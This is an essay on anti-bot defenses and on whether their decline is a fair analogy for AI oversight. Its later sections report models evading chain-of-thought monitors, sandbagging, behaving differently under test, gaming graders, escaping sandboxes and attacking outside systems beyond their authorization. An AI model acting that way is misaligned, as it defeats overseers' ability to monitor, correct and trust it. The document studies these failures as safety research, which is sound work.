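A device check doesn't stop one person from using ten phones. Adler and colleagues (2024) proposed personhood credentials to set limits per person instead. An issuer, such as a government office, gives each person at most one credential. The person can use it to show a website that they are a real person who doesn't already have an account there, without revealing their name.

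The credential produces a different pseudonym for each website, for example by hashing a secret on the person's phone together with the website's name. Someone who tries to open a second account gets the same pseudonym again, so the website can refuse. Two websites see unrelated pseudonyms, so they can't tell that they share a customer. This would solve the problem in ticket lotteries, where a broker with 3,100 accounts has 3,100 chances to win.

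World ID, launched in 2023 as Worldcoin by a company that Sam Altman co-founded, is the best-known attempt to build such a system. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and converts the iris pattern into a code, which the company's system compares with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If there is no match, the person's phone receives a credential. The person can later use the phone to prove to a website that they are enrolled, without revealing which enrolled person they are.

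The comparison produces more false matches as the system grows. Suppose the codes of two different people match by chance once in a trillion comparisons. With a billion members, about one honest newcomer in a thousand would match an existing member and be unable to enroll. Among the next billion newcomers, more than a million would be wrongly rejected and need a way to appeal.

### Agents that sign their requests

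Personhood credentials don't help a website that wants to admit some programs and not others. According to Rijo, bots made 57.4% of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in the week to June 5, 2026. Some of them, such as search engines' crawlers, are welcome on most sites. They usually identify themselves by a name in each request, which anyone can copy, or by their network address, which may belong to a cloud company that rents it to many customers.

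With Web Bot Auth, a company signs the requests that its bot or AI agent sends. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the procedure. The company publishes its public keys at a web address. Each request carries that address, a signature, and the times when the signature becomes valid and expires. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can then block or admit the agent based on that address.

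This is much the same idea as DKIM for email, and it has the same limitation. A valid signature shows that someone with one of the company's keys signed the request, but not that the agent is harmless or that a customer authorized what it is doing. A dishonest operator can abandon one web address and start again with another. Meunier and Major say that the system is for honest operators who want websites to recognize their programs, and that a missing signature is not evidence about the sender either way.

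Meunier (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, presented the first drafts to the IETF in May 2025. The working group that took them up planned to finish the main specifications by the end of April 2026, according to *web-bot-auth*, but they were still drafts in September. Cloudflare already checks the signatures for websites it protects, and OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか?* (2026) reports that Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents, is promoting the system together with Cloudflare. Browserbase argues that websites should check whether a visitor is trustworthy rather than whether it is human, but it has a commercial interest in this because its customers' agents need to get into websites.

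### What still gets weaker as machines improve

The signatures in these systems, like those in DKIM and code signing, are largely safe from the advances in machine ability that weakened CAPTCHAs. But an attacker usually doesn't have to forge one, because it is easier to get a real token dishonestly.

Device farms collect tokens using racks of real, software-controlled phones. Suppose a used phone costs $100, lasts two years and can collect 50 tokens a day. Each token then costs about 0.27 cents, not much more than a solving service charges for a CAPTCHA. If the attester allows only five tokens a day, the cost rises to 2.7 cents. Much of the protection comes from the limit on each device, but a strict limit also affects people who visit a lot of websites.

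People can also rent out or sell their identities, just as they sell CAPTCHA solutions. In 2023, World IDs were reportedly on sale for about $30, which is 30,000 times the price of a solved CAPTCHA. A spammer who earns $0.00001 per message would have to send three million messages from one account to recover the $30. But a ticket broker who buys four tickets with each identity and makes $49 per ticket would earn $196, so buying identities would still be worthwhile.

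Stolen keys are a particular problem for Web Bot Auth because it has no way to cancel a key immediately. The company that owns the key can remove it from the published list, but websites keep using their saved copies until these expire. If the copies last a day, as in Meunier and Major's example, a thief could impersonate the company's agent for up to a day after the key is removed. Someone who intercepts a signed request may also be able to reuse it until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that requests expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare recommends about a minute.

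Some of these weaknesses do get worse as machines improve. AI systems that find flaws in software can help thieves get into the phones and servers that hold the keys. Better AI also threatens enrollment. Adler and colleagues base their proposal partly on AI's inability to pass for a person face to face. That is also a capability gap, though probably a more lasting one than the inability to read distorted letters. The gap is much smaller for an issuer that enrolls people by video call, as the deepfake call at Arup showed. World has added a face check on the phone to make rented identities harder to use, but better deepfakes may defeat that too.

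None of these systems can detect whether the owner of a valid credential is letting an AI agent use it. They do limit how many credentials a person can get, and some also give a website someone to hold responsible. If a person's agent posts a thousand fake reviews under one pseudonym, the website can block that pseudonym, and the person can't simply get another.

### Who gets left out, and who decides

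People with a ten-year-old phone or a homemade operating system may not be able to get a device token, and people who lack identity papers or live far from an Orb may not be able to get a personhood credential. Anubis can also block crawlers run by volunteers who archive websites, along with the commercial ones. Techaro, the project behind Anubis, calls the software "a bit of a nuclear response" and warns that it may keep out the Internet Archive unless the website's owner makes an exception.

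Bots can also use the alternative route that websites are usually urged to offer people without attested phones. If a website accepts either an attested phone or a solved CAPTCHA, attackers will solve the CAPTCHA. The website can restrict newcomers on this route at first, for example by limiting how many messages they can send. This is fairer than turning them away but still leaves them worse off than people with new phones.

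Privacy Pass can in principle reduce surveillance, since a token reveals much less than the cookies and browsing records behind a risk score. Personhood credentials could offer similar protection, but enrollment often requires sensitive information, and a person can't replace an iris as they would a password. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting iris scans in the country. If credentials became widespread, websites that now ask for nothing could start requiring one, and a government could later demand a version that lets it trace people.

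The objection about control by a few companies is harder to answer. Apple decides which of its devices are in good standing, and Cloudflare checks both people's tokens and agents' signatures for a large number of websites. More issuers would spread this power but weaken privacy, because each token shows which issuer signed it. A visitor whose issuer has only 50 users is hidden among at most 50 people. One solution is to have several attesters behind each issuer. In Davidson and colleagues' design, the website doesn't learn which attester approved a visitor, so it can't treat owners of one brand of phone differently. But the issuer still chooses which attesters to trust.

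Web Bot Auth is more open in this respect, since anyone can publish keys without asking permission or registering with each website. A new search engine could do so in an afternoon. But if websites admit only crawlers they already know, they will turn it away despite its signature, and it will have the same difficulty as a small mail server that authenticates its mail perfectly but has no reputation.

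## How long each defense lasted and what decided it

Most of the older defenses have been around long enough to compare, but Privacy Pass tokens and signed agent requests are too new to have much of a record. The table below shows when someone first published evidence that attackers could beat each defense. For CAPTCHAs, that means a program that solved at least 1% of challenges. The other defenses have no agreed threshold, so the table gives the result itself. The intervals are differences between calendar years, so they can be off by almost a year.

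| Defense | Introduced | First published break | Years | Status | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus signatures | Late 1980s | 1990, a virus with no constant part | A few | In use | Emulators, behavior monitoring, file reputation |
| EZ-Gimpy | 2000 | 2002, about 80% | 2 | Replaced in 2004 | Random letters and digits |
| Learned spam filters | 2002 | 2005, half of blocked spam got through with added words | 3 | In use | Retrained filters |
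| reCAPTCHA, text | 2007 | 2009, 5% to 17.5% | 2 | Shut down in 2018 | Checkbox and image grid |
| Asirra | 2007 | 2008, 10.3% | 1 | Discontinued | None |
| Geetest's slider | 2012 | By 2021, 96% | Up to 9 | In use | None yet |
| reCAPTCHA, image grid | 2014 | 2016, 70.78% | 2 | In use | Risk scores |
| Blink rule for deepfakes | 2018 | By 2023, fakes that blinked | Up to 5 | Obsolete | Other visual clues |
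| reCAPTCHA v3 risk score | 2018 | 2019, 97% | 1 | In use | None yet |
| DetectGPT | 2023 | 2023, detection fell from 70.3% to 4.6% | 0 | Outperformed | Commercial detectors |
| Anubis | 2025 | 2025, crawlers that solved it | 0 | In use | None yet |

The v3 row is doubtful. The 2019 paper's title gives v3 as the target, but Guerar and colleagues list the paper as an attack on the earlier checkbox.

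### Which date to count

The text version of reCAPTCHA lasted two, six or eleven years, depending on what counts as its end. Wilkins announced his attack in 2009. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), Goodfellow and colleagues reported near-perfect accuracy on reCAPTCHA's hardest images. They had built their program to read house numbers for Google's maps, and it had already extracted nearly 100 million. Google declared the text version outdated in May 2016 and shut it down in April 2018, according to its *Changelog*. In *Google dismiss recaptcha v1* (2018), Backit asked about the shutdown because some websites still depended on the old version. Google's support team replied by citing the company's 2014 announcement that AI could solve the hardest distorted text.

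*Breaking reCAPTCHA*, by Baecher, Büscher and colleagues, distinguishes four major designs of this version by November 2010, so treating it as a single defense is also misleading. Google made changes shortly before researcher Chad Houck presented an attack in August 2010. The changes defeated several of his algorithms, but he quickly developed others, according to Dark Reading's *Researcher Cracks ReCAPTCHA* (2010). He estimated that he could solve about 10% of the third design and 30% of the fourth, so Google's redesign may have made the test weaker.

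Criminals may also break a defense long before anyone publishes an attack. The owner of Captchabot, a solving service, told Krebs on Security in 2010 that his workers received only the puzzles its software couldn't solve, but the service owner whom Motoyama and colleagues interviewed that year called such software a waste of time. If Captchabot's owner was telling the truth, some tests had already failed in practice, on unknown dates that the table can't include.

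Researchers tend to attack famous tests. Guerar and colleagues complained in 2021 that many researchers were still attacking traditional designs and ignoring newer ones. Tests that use a phone's motion sensors remained unbeaten, but researchers had not properly studied their security. Geetest may have lasted nine years partly because researchers neglected it too.

A test that machines can beat can still be worth having. In 2026, Ng Chong of United Nations University built a tool that sometimes gets past reCAPTCHA v2 without being shown a picture. But he said in Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* that CAPTCHAs remain widespread because they are familiar, cheap and easy to set up.

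### Are lifespans getting shorter?

The latest defenses in the table are bound to look short-lived, because the table includes only defenses that have already failed. It was made in 2026, so a defense from 2025 that will hold until 2031 has no interval yet and is left out. The table's last two intervals are zero, but for this reason they don't establish the common claim that each new defense lasts less time than the one before.

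Some older CAPTCHAs were also broken quickly. According to the dates in Guerar and colleagues' survey, Megaupload's CAPTCHA, which used overlapping letters, appeared in 2010 and was broken the same year by a program that solved 78% of the challenges. Avatar CAPTCHA, which asked visitors to tell real faces from computer-drawn ones, appeared and was broken in 2012. Two other face tests appeared in 2014 and were broken in 2015.

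The trend also depends on the threshold. These are the figures for the three tests with the best records:

| Test | Years until a program reached 1% | Years until a program reached 90% | Years in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-Gimpy | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| reCAPTCHA, text | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| reCAPTCHA, image grid | 2 | 10 | 12 so far |

By the 1% threshold, lifespans did not change between 2000 and 2014, but by the other two measures they got longer. Three numbers in random order have a one-in-six chance of increasing from first to last, so the record is too small to show whether lifespans are getting longer or shorter. The ten-year figure for the image grid may also be too high or too low, because the 100% reported in 2024 was for whole sessions, not single grids.

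### What the survivors had in common

Six conditions seem to have helped defenders:

- Honest users don't need any particular ability to get through.
- The defender keeps receiving fresh, correctly labeled examples of attacks.
- The defender can use the same new technology as the attacker.
- Attackers can't try as often as they like and see the result.
- A new version costs the defender less than it costs the attacker.
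- The defender can tolerate some failures.

In the table below, a defense gets 1 point for each condition it meets and half a point if it partly meets it.

| Defense | No ability needed | Fresh labels | Shared technology | Hard to test | Cheap new versions | Tolerable failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned spam filters, mass advertising | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 5 |
| Detectors of machine-written text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 3½ |
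| Hidden risk scores | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 3 |
| Learned spam filters, targeted fraud | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Virus signatures | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| Anubis | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1½ |
| Image grids | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Distorted text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Rules of thumb for spotting fakes | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

These scores are rough judgments, made with knowledge of how each case turned out. Weighting the conditions equally is also arbitrary. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, so nine rows are too few to show which conditions matter most.

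The two rows for spam filters cover the same technology, used against advertising and against targeted fraud. Filters do much worse against fraud, where reports are rare and misses are expensive, so machine learning alone can't explain their success against advertising.

CAPTCHAs had another weakness because everybody had to be able to pass them. Websites offered an audio version for people who couldn't see the pictures, and attackers could choose it to avoid the picture puzzle, however hard that was. In 2011, researchers' software solved only 1.5% of reCAPTCHA's audio challenges, which had other voices in the background. In 2017, a program called unCaptcha solved 85% of the audio challenges in the version then in use, mostly by sending the recordings to free online speech recognition services.

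The cost of new CAPTCHA versions shifted to attackers. In October 2008, the spam program Xrumer could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of several major forum packages. Motoyama and colleagues found that versions of two of these packages released soon afterward had new CAPTCHAs that Xrumer could not solve. By August 2009, Xrumer's author had added a connection to human solving services. Another developer asked $6,500 for a program that solved reCAPTCHA, but Google could make the program useless with one redesign.

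In 2023, attackers still had to train a program for each new kind of object in a picture grid, according to *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023). General AI models have largely removed that need. The full title of *Robot Visions* (2026) describes breaking reCAPTCHA "at Zero Cost and Zero Shot", where "zero shot" means without training on examples of the task.

### The cases that don't fit

Image grids score only 1 but have been in use for twelve years. Much of their protection comes from the cookies, address checks and limits on repeated attempts used with them, which the score mostly leaves out. People may also have stayed slightly more accurate than programs for longer than the first break suggests. *Dazed & Confused* reports a human accuracy of 93% on the grid, compared with 85% for a published program, though the two results come from different pictures.

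Virus signatures have lasted more than 35 years with a score of 1½. They are still used alongside newer methods, as a first check that needs little computing power. A low score may therefore predict that a defense will fail when used alone, but not that people will stop using it.

Developers of detectors for machine-written text can generate as many labeled examples as they want from each new model, and they can use the latest technology. But a student can reword an essay at home, check it with a public detector until it passes, and then submit it only once. Spammers can test their messages too, but they have to keep sending them in bulk afterward, which gives the filter new examples.

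Conditions not listed in the table also affected how long a defense lasted. reCAPTCHA's text version held out better than most distorted-text tests, and Baecher and colleagues give two likely reasons. Google ran it centrally, so a repair reached every website at once, whereas forum owners who had to update their own test kept the broken version if they didn't install the update. Its words had also already defeated two text recognition programs. Google kept the code secret, so Baecher and colleagues couldn't generate real practice images the way Mori and Malik had for Yahoo's test. They imitated the images with an ordinary typeface and still solved at least 5% of the tests.

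### When both sides invest more

A single ranking also doesn't show how a contest can change as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that growing investment often helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Their main example from computing is the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D and repairs them. As long as neither A nor D is greater than N, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

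A × (N − D) / N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has about 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25. If each finds 90, the number falls to about 9, and if both find all 100, it falls to zero. Doubling both budgets can therefore make attacks easier or harder, depending on how many flaws each side already finds.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

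- A defender who fully covers one point of attack makes an attack there almost useless.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any one.

Redesigning distorted-text CAPTCHAs favored websites around 2009, when new solvers were expensive. As both sides invested more, attackers eventually gained the advantage, because even the hardest text that people could read didn't stop a good program.

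Virus signatures fail the second condition because antivirus companies can't list a trillion versions of one virus, however much they spend. A company can block nearly every virus by allowing only ten approved programs, but few people could work under that rule.

Mass-market spam comes closest to the pattern. Spammers easily beat early keyword rules, but large providers later saw so much mail that they could quickly learn each new disguise. However, the improvement came largely from a new method, which Garfinkel and Dafoe treat separately from investing more in an old one. Filters also always miss some spam. If spammers send twice as much and the miss rate stays the same, twice as much gets through. In the paper's model of missile defense, each incoming missile likewise has some chance of getting past the interceptors, and if both sides double their missiles, the expected number of hits also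 doubles. Email users are better off only because an extra unwanted advertisement does far less harm than an extra missile hit.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing for future work. Targeted fraud probably doesn't fit the pattern, because a company can't check for every possible lie. A rule requiring a callback before every large payment comes closer to fitting, because it applies whatever the lie is.

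In their own example, software flaws, the formula assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. But an attacker who studies the defender's update, as exploit_agent did, can learn how to attack computers that haven't installed it. If both sides use similar AI tools, though, they may find many of the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe say would help the defender.

*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* argues that better attack technology doesn't necessarily lead to more successful attacks. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, but the Secret Service changed its methods to prevent more assassinations. Websites similarly added risk scores and limits when their puzzles failed. But a ticket seller that also earns fees from brokers' purchases has much less reason to adapt than the Secret Service did.

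## Whether these cases are a fair analogy for AI oversight and evaluation

CAPTCHAs, spam filters and ticket rules protect people from programs that somebody else controls. AI developers also have to protect people from their own models. Some of their assurances, like Yahoo's distorted words, depend on a machine being unable to do something, so they no longer hold once it can.

Some safeguards don't depend on the machine being weak. A model on a computer with no network connection can't send an email, however capable it is. But if a developer argues that its model is safe because it can't plan a serious cyberattack, that argument may not apply to the next model.

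### Arguments from inability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Six industries in the UK use them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to AI. They sorted the possible arguments into four groups, which they illustrate with reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant.
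- **Control:** the robber is in jail.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal.
- **Deference:** the head of the security service says that the diamond is secure.

An inability argument claims that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nobody restricted it. To support this, testers list ways the model, or someone using it, might cause one. For each, they design a safe task that any model capable of the harm could also do. If the model fails these tasks even after training on examples of people doing them, it presumably can't cause the catastrophe either. The developer must also argue that the model won't acquire the ability while it is in use, and that the testers are about as inventive as the people who might misuse it.

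One of the sample tasks is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In 2024, failing it would have been some evidence that a model couldn't support itself and spread on the internet. By April 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had got past the CAPTCHAs on a software registry and opened an account there.

Clymer and colleagues think tests for dangerous abilities can provide strong evidence about weak models, but rate the tests "weak" on scalability because a model that could automate half of the mental work in a large economy would probably have some of those abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar prediction and adds that the alternatives to inability arguments did not yet have well-established methods. Specialists therefore expected these assurances to stop holding as models improved, and were less sure that anything would be ready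 to replace them.

Like CAPTCHAs, control arguments depend on the machine being weak, because they assume that an AI trying to cause harm couldn't get around the safeguards. A trustworthiness argument doesn't have this problem, because it claims that the AI wouldn't try to cause harm even if it were capable of it.

How long an inability argument lasts depends on the margin between what the model can do and what the harm requires. If the length of task that a model can manage keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

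time left = doubling time × log₂(hours the harm requires / hours the model can manage)

Suppose a harmful project would take an expert 160 hours, the model can manage 10-hour tasks, and that figure doubles every four months. The model would reach 160 hours after four doublings, or 16 months. If it can already manage 40-hour tasks, it would take only eight months. The argument that the model is too weak for the project may fail sooner if "manage" means succeeding half of the time, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success in a hundred attempts, as with CAPTCHAs.

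Safety cases do have one advantage over CAPTCHAs, which is a planned way to retire them. Clymer and colleagues propose that each safety case apply for a fixed period and that auditors withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case. Websites had no such procedure for reCAPTCHA's distorted text, which stayed in service for more than four years after Google's researchers reported that their software could read it almost perfectly.

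### Reading a model's reasoning

The closest analogue to the CAPTCHA in current AI oversight is probably chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a monitor, usually another model, reads it for signs of misbehavior. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues write in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* that this can work "only if models cannot control what they verbalize."

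OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a March 2026 test in which 13 models were asked to solve problems while following a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. No frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time. The subtitle, "Why a limitation of frontier models is reassuring for AI safety," plainly describes a capability-gap defense. OpenAI said it didn't know why the models were so bad at this or whether they would stay that way, and proposed repeating the test as an early warning.

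The warning came within six months, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra followed such rules in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor when both wrote chains of thought of similar length. OpenAI calculated the 15.4% differently, so it isn't directly comparable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, though most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed it to evade monitors.

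Astra can also do more without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that it can do tasks this way that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had forecast 30 minutes for the end of the decade.

However, the gap has not closed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside innocent-looking text. But it warned that it could soon lose much of its confidence in current monitoring if later models continue the trend.

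### The fixed human standard

United Nations University's *CAPTCHAs losing ground to AI* describes the premise of the CAPTCHA as "collapsing". Programs improved while people's abilities stayed the same, and oversight has a similar limit wherever a person must judge a model's work. Reviewers can specialize and use better tools, but their reading speed won't increase as quickly as models improve.

Tests of AI models also become too easy as the models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, times skilled professionals on software tasks and uses those times to estimate the longest task each model can complete half of the time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. Just over three months later, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a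 notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

Longer tasks require more human labor because people have to do them first. If METR wanted three professionals to attempt each of 30 tasks, at 160 hours per attempt, the work would take 14,400 hours, or about seven years full-time for one person.

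This may be less serious than it sounds. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two people who build benchmarks discuss why it isn't so alarming when models master one, and how AI can speed up work on the next. One of Epoch's benchmarks consists of unsolved math problems, much like von Ahn and colleagues' idea of basing CAPTCHAs on unsolved AI problems. This benchmark doesn't require timing a person on the problems, but someone must still be able to recognize a correct answer.

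People inside the companies also had trouble keeping up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its system for checking training tasks was "under strain" by spring 2026 because the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. In September, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not warned of misbehavior as severe as the Mythos 5 incident.

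This last failure only partly supports the analogy. A CAPTCHA fails when programs get better at a task its designers had in mind. Anthropic's auditors had never tested the situation that led to the incident, an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within its intended limits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, had already broken into outside systems during a similar exercise in January. More capable models can do more damage in an untested situation, but a gap in the tests can cause trouble with models at any level of ability.

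### What a developer can do that a website can't

A website has to guess who or what sent the requests it receives, whereas an AI developer has the model itself and can train it, inspect it, restrict it and switch it off.

AI developers can roll back, experiment on or pause their own systems, which Yahoo could not do with a spammer's program. Anthropic used this advantage in February 2026, when it saw signs that a model in training was learning to fool its grading system. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. Anthropic also trained another model on 80 flawed tasks to find out what it would learn from them, and that model became willing to attack simulated outside systems for a better score. In August, OpenAI kept many of its Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security rules.

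Retraining can apparently help a lot. OpenAI built a test based on an incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the previous model went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases and Astra did so in none. But OpenAI already knew about this kind of failure when it designed the test, much as Lowd and Meek tested their retrained spam filter on an attack it had already seen.

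The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra a different test, with simulated internet access. Astra acted maliciously toward outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave better in a real one. Still, the 0% on OpenAI's own test doesn't hold in every similar situation.

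Inspection is a less secure advantage than it seems, because reading a chain of thought also relies on machines being weak. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of a design called a looped Transformer in Astra. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Developers can avoid such designs, but they may then fall behind competitors that use them.

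Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, so they don't have to rely on what the model writes. This may eventually be a much better form of inspection. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 incident, the results only weakly suggested that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

The power to switch a model off is useful only if someone notices a problem in time, and nobody noticed the Mythos 5 incident for months. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, also removes this power, because anyone can then run a copy.

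### Whether the model is an adversary

People use bots to get past CAPTCHAs, but an AI model may not be trying to defeat anything. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents, and OpenAI judged Astra better behaved than its predecessor even though Astra was better at evading monitors. This difference is important because a model that reliably behaves well doesn't have to become more dangerous as its abilities increase.

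But a model can get past a safeguard without intending to. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its incidents, one kind missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitor would have failed the same way whether the model was mistaken or lying.

A criminal who uses a model to commit fraud is also an adversary, just as a spammer with a bot is. Clymer and colleagues' inability arguments therefore cover what people could do with a model as well as what it might do by itself.

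Good behavior is also hard to demonstrate, because a model that can detect tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found little misbehavior in Astra but didn't consider this strong evidence, partly because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it might be in a test. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of the samples included such a mention.

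### Overseers with AI of their own

Overseers can use AI themselves, much as email providers used machine learning against spam. After four known incidents, Anthropic ran a simple scan over about 481 million records of its models' work, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. At one minute per record, one person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to review them. The search found the four incidents again and nothing else as severe.

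But spam filters can afford to make mistakes. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while a system is in use. Suppose a model makes 1,000 independent attempts at something catastrophic in that time. A monitor that misses one attempt in 1,000 would let at least one through with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The monitor could miss only about one attempt in a million if the probability is to stay below 0.1%. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would need about three million test attempts without a miss.

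A thousand attempts is a pessimistic assumption. If the model made only one, a monitor that misses one in 1,000 would be good enough. Training a model to behave well therefore allows the monitor to be much less accurate, even if neither safeguard is reliable by itself.

Spam filters are retrained on the misses that users report, but if a model conceals something, nobody can label the record as a failure. Targeted fraud is therefore a better precedent than mass advertising. There may also be no opportunity to retrain the filter after a large enough catastrophe.

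Developers can learn from smaller failures. Anthropic has added the situation it had missed to its pre-release tests, and its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents. These lessons will be enough to prevent the worst failures only if those failures resemble the earlier, smaller ones.

### The nearest precedent for each safeguard

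**Capability tests** most resemble CAPTCHAs, except that the program's own developer may be relieved when it fails. A website's operator usually doesn't know when a bot has passed a CAPTCHA, but a developer knows when its model has passed a capability test and can then tighten other safeguards. A test that every new model passes still shows that the models have reached a certain level, but not how far beyond it they are.

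The analogy is also weak because a model might underperform deliberately to seem harmless, while a bot has no reason to fail a CAPTCHA on purpose. Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to. Clymer and colleagues recommend training a model on examples of the task, which should bring out an ability it isn't showing, but they note that researchers don't yet understand well when this works.

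**Monitoring by people** most resembles spotting fakes by eye. A reviewer who expects a deceptive model to sound suspicious may do no better than an employee who expects a fraudulent letter to be misspelled. In its July report, Anthropic largely accepted Claude's statements that it believed the internet was simulated, and later regretted basing such strong claims on them.

A reviewer can gather far more evidence than someone watching a five-second video. Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from several points in the record, changed the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. Making it clearer that the environment was real didn't meaningfully change its behavior, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. This is more like calling the chief financial officer back to check than studying his face on a video call. However, it takes too long to do for every record.

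An AI monitor resembles a learned spam filter, and reassuring reasoning can mislead it much as a few innocent words misled Lowd and Meek's filters. Monitors can examine what a model does as well as what it writes, just as filters also check which server sent a message. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that could see Astra's actions caught considerably more sabotage than those that saw only its reasoning.

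The comparison fails when the monitor and the model come from the same developer. Spammers don't build the filters they try to evade, but OpenAI used Astra's predecessor to monitor Astra in some tests. Two such similar models may well share some blind spots.

Containing an AI model is most like running a suspected virus in an antivirus company's emulator. A model that recognizes a test may change its behavior, as some viruses do when they detect an emulator. An antivirus company can delete a dangerous file after testing it, but a developer wants the model to do useful work, which usually means eventually connecting it to real systems.

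Software containment may also weaken as models get better at finding flaws. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic's own incidents required no such skill, because somebody had left the internet connection open. Anthropic acknowledged that it had mostly relied on that one layer of defense.

**Legal accountability** has its closest precedent in the laws against ticket bots, which also depend on someone detecting violations. The developers of leading models are much easier to find than an anonymous bot operator, and they have assets and reputations to lose. But they may also have a commercial reason not to look for violations, like a ticket seller that earns fees from brokers. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents, with access to records and employees for an initial eight weeks, but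 it did so voluntarily.

The comparison with ticket laws is limited because AI could do much more harm than ticket scalping. A court can take a broker's profits after the concert. Clymer and colleagues are concerned with catastrophes that might kill thousands of people or cause billions of dollars in damage, which a company might be unable to pay for and a court could not undo. In those cases, the law would have to make developers more careful beforehand.
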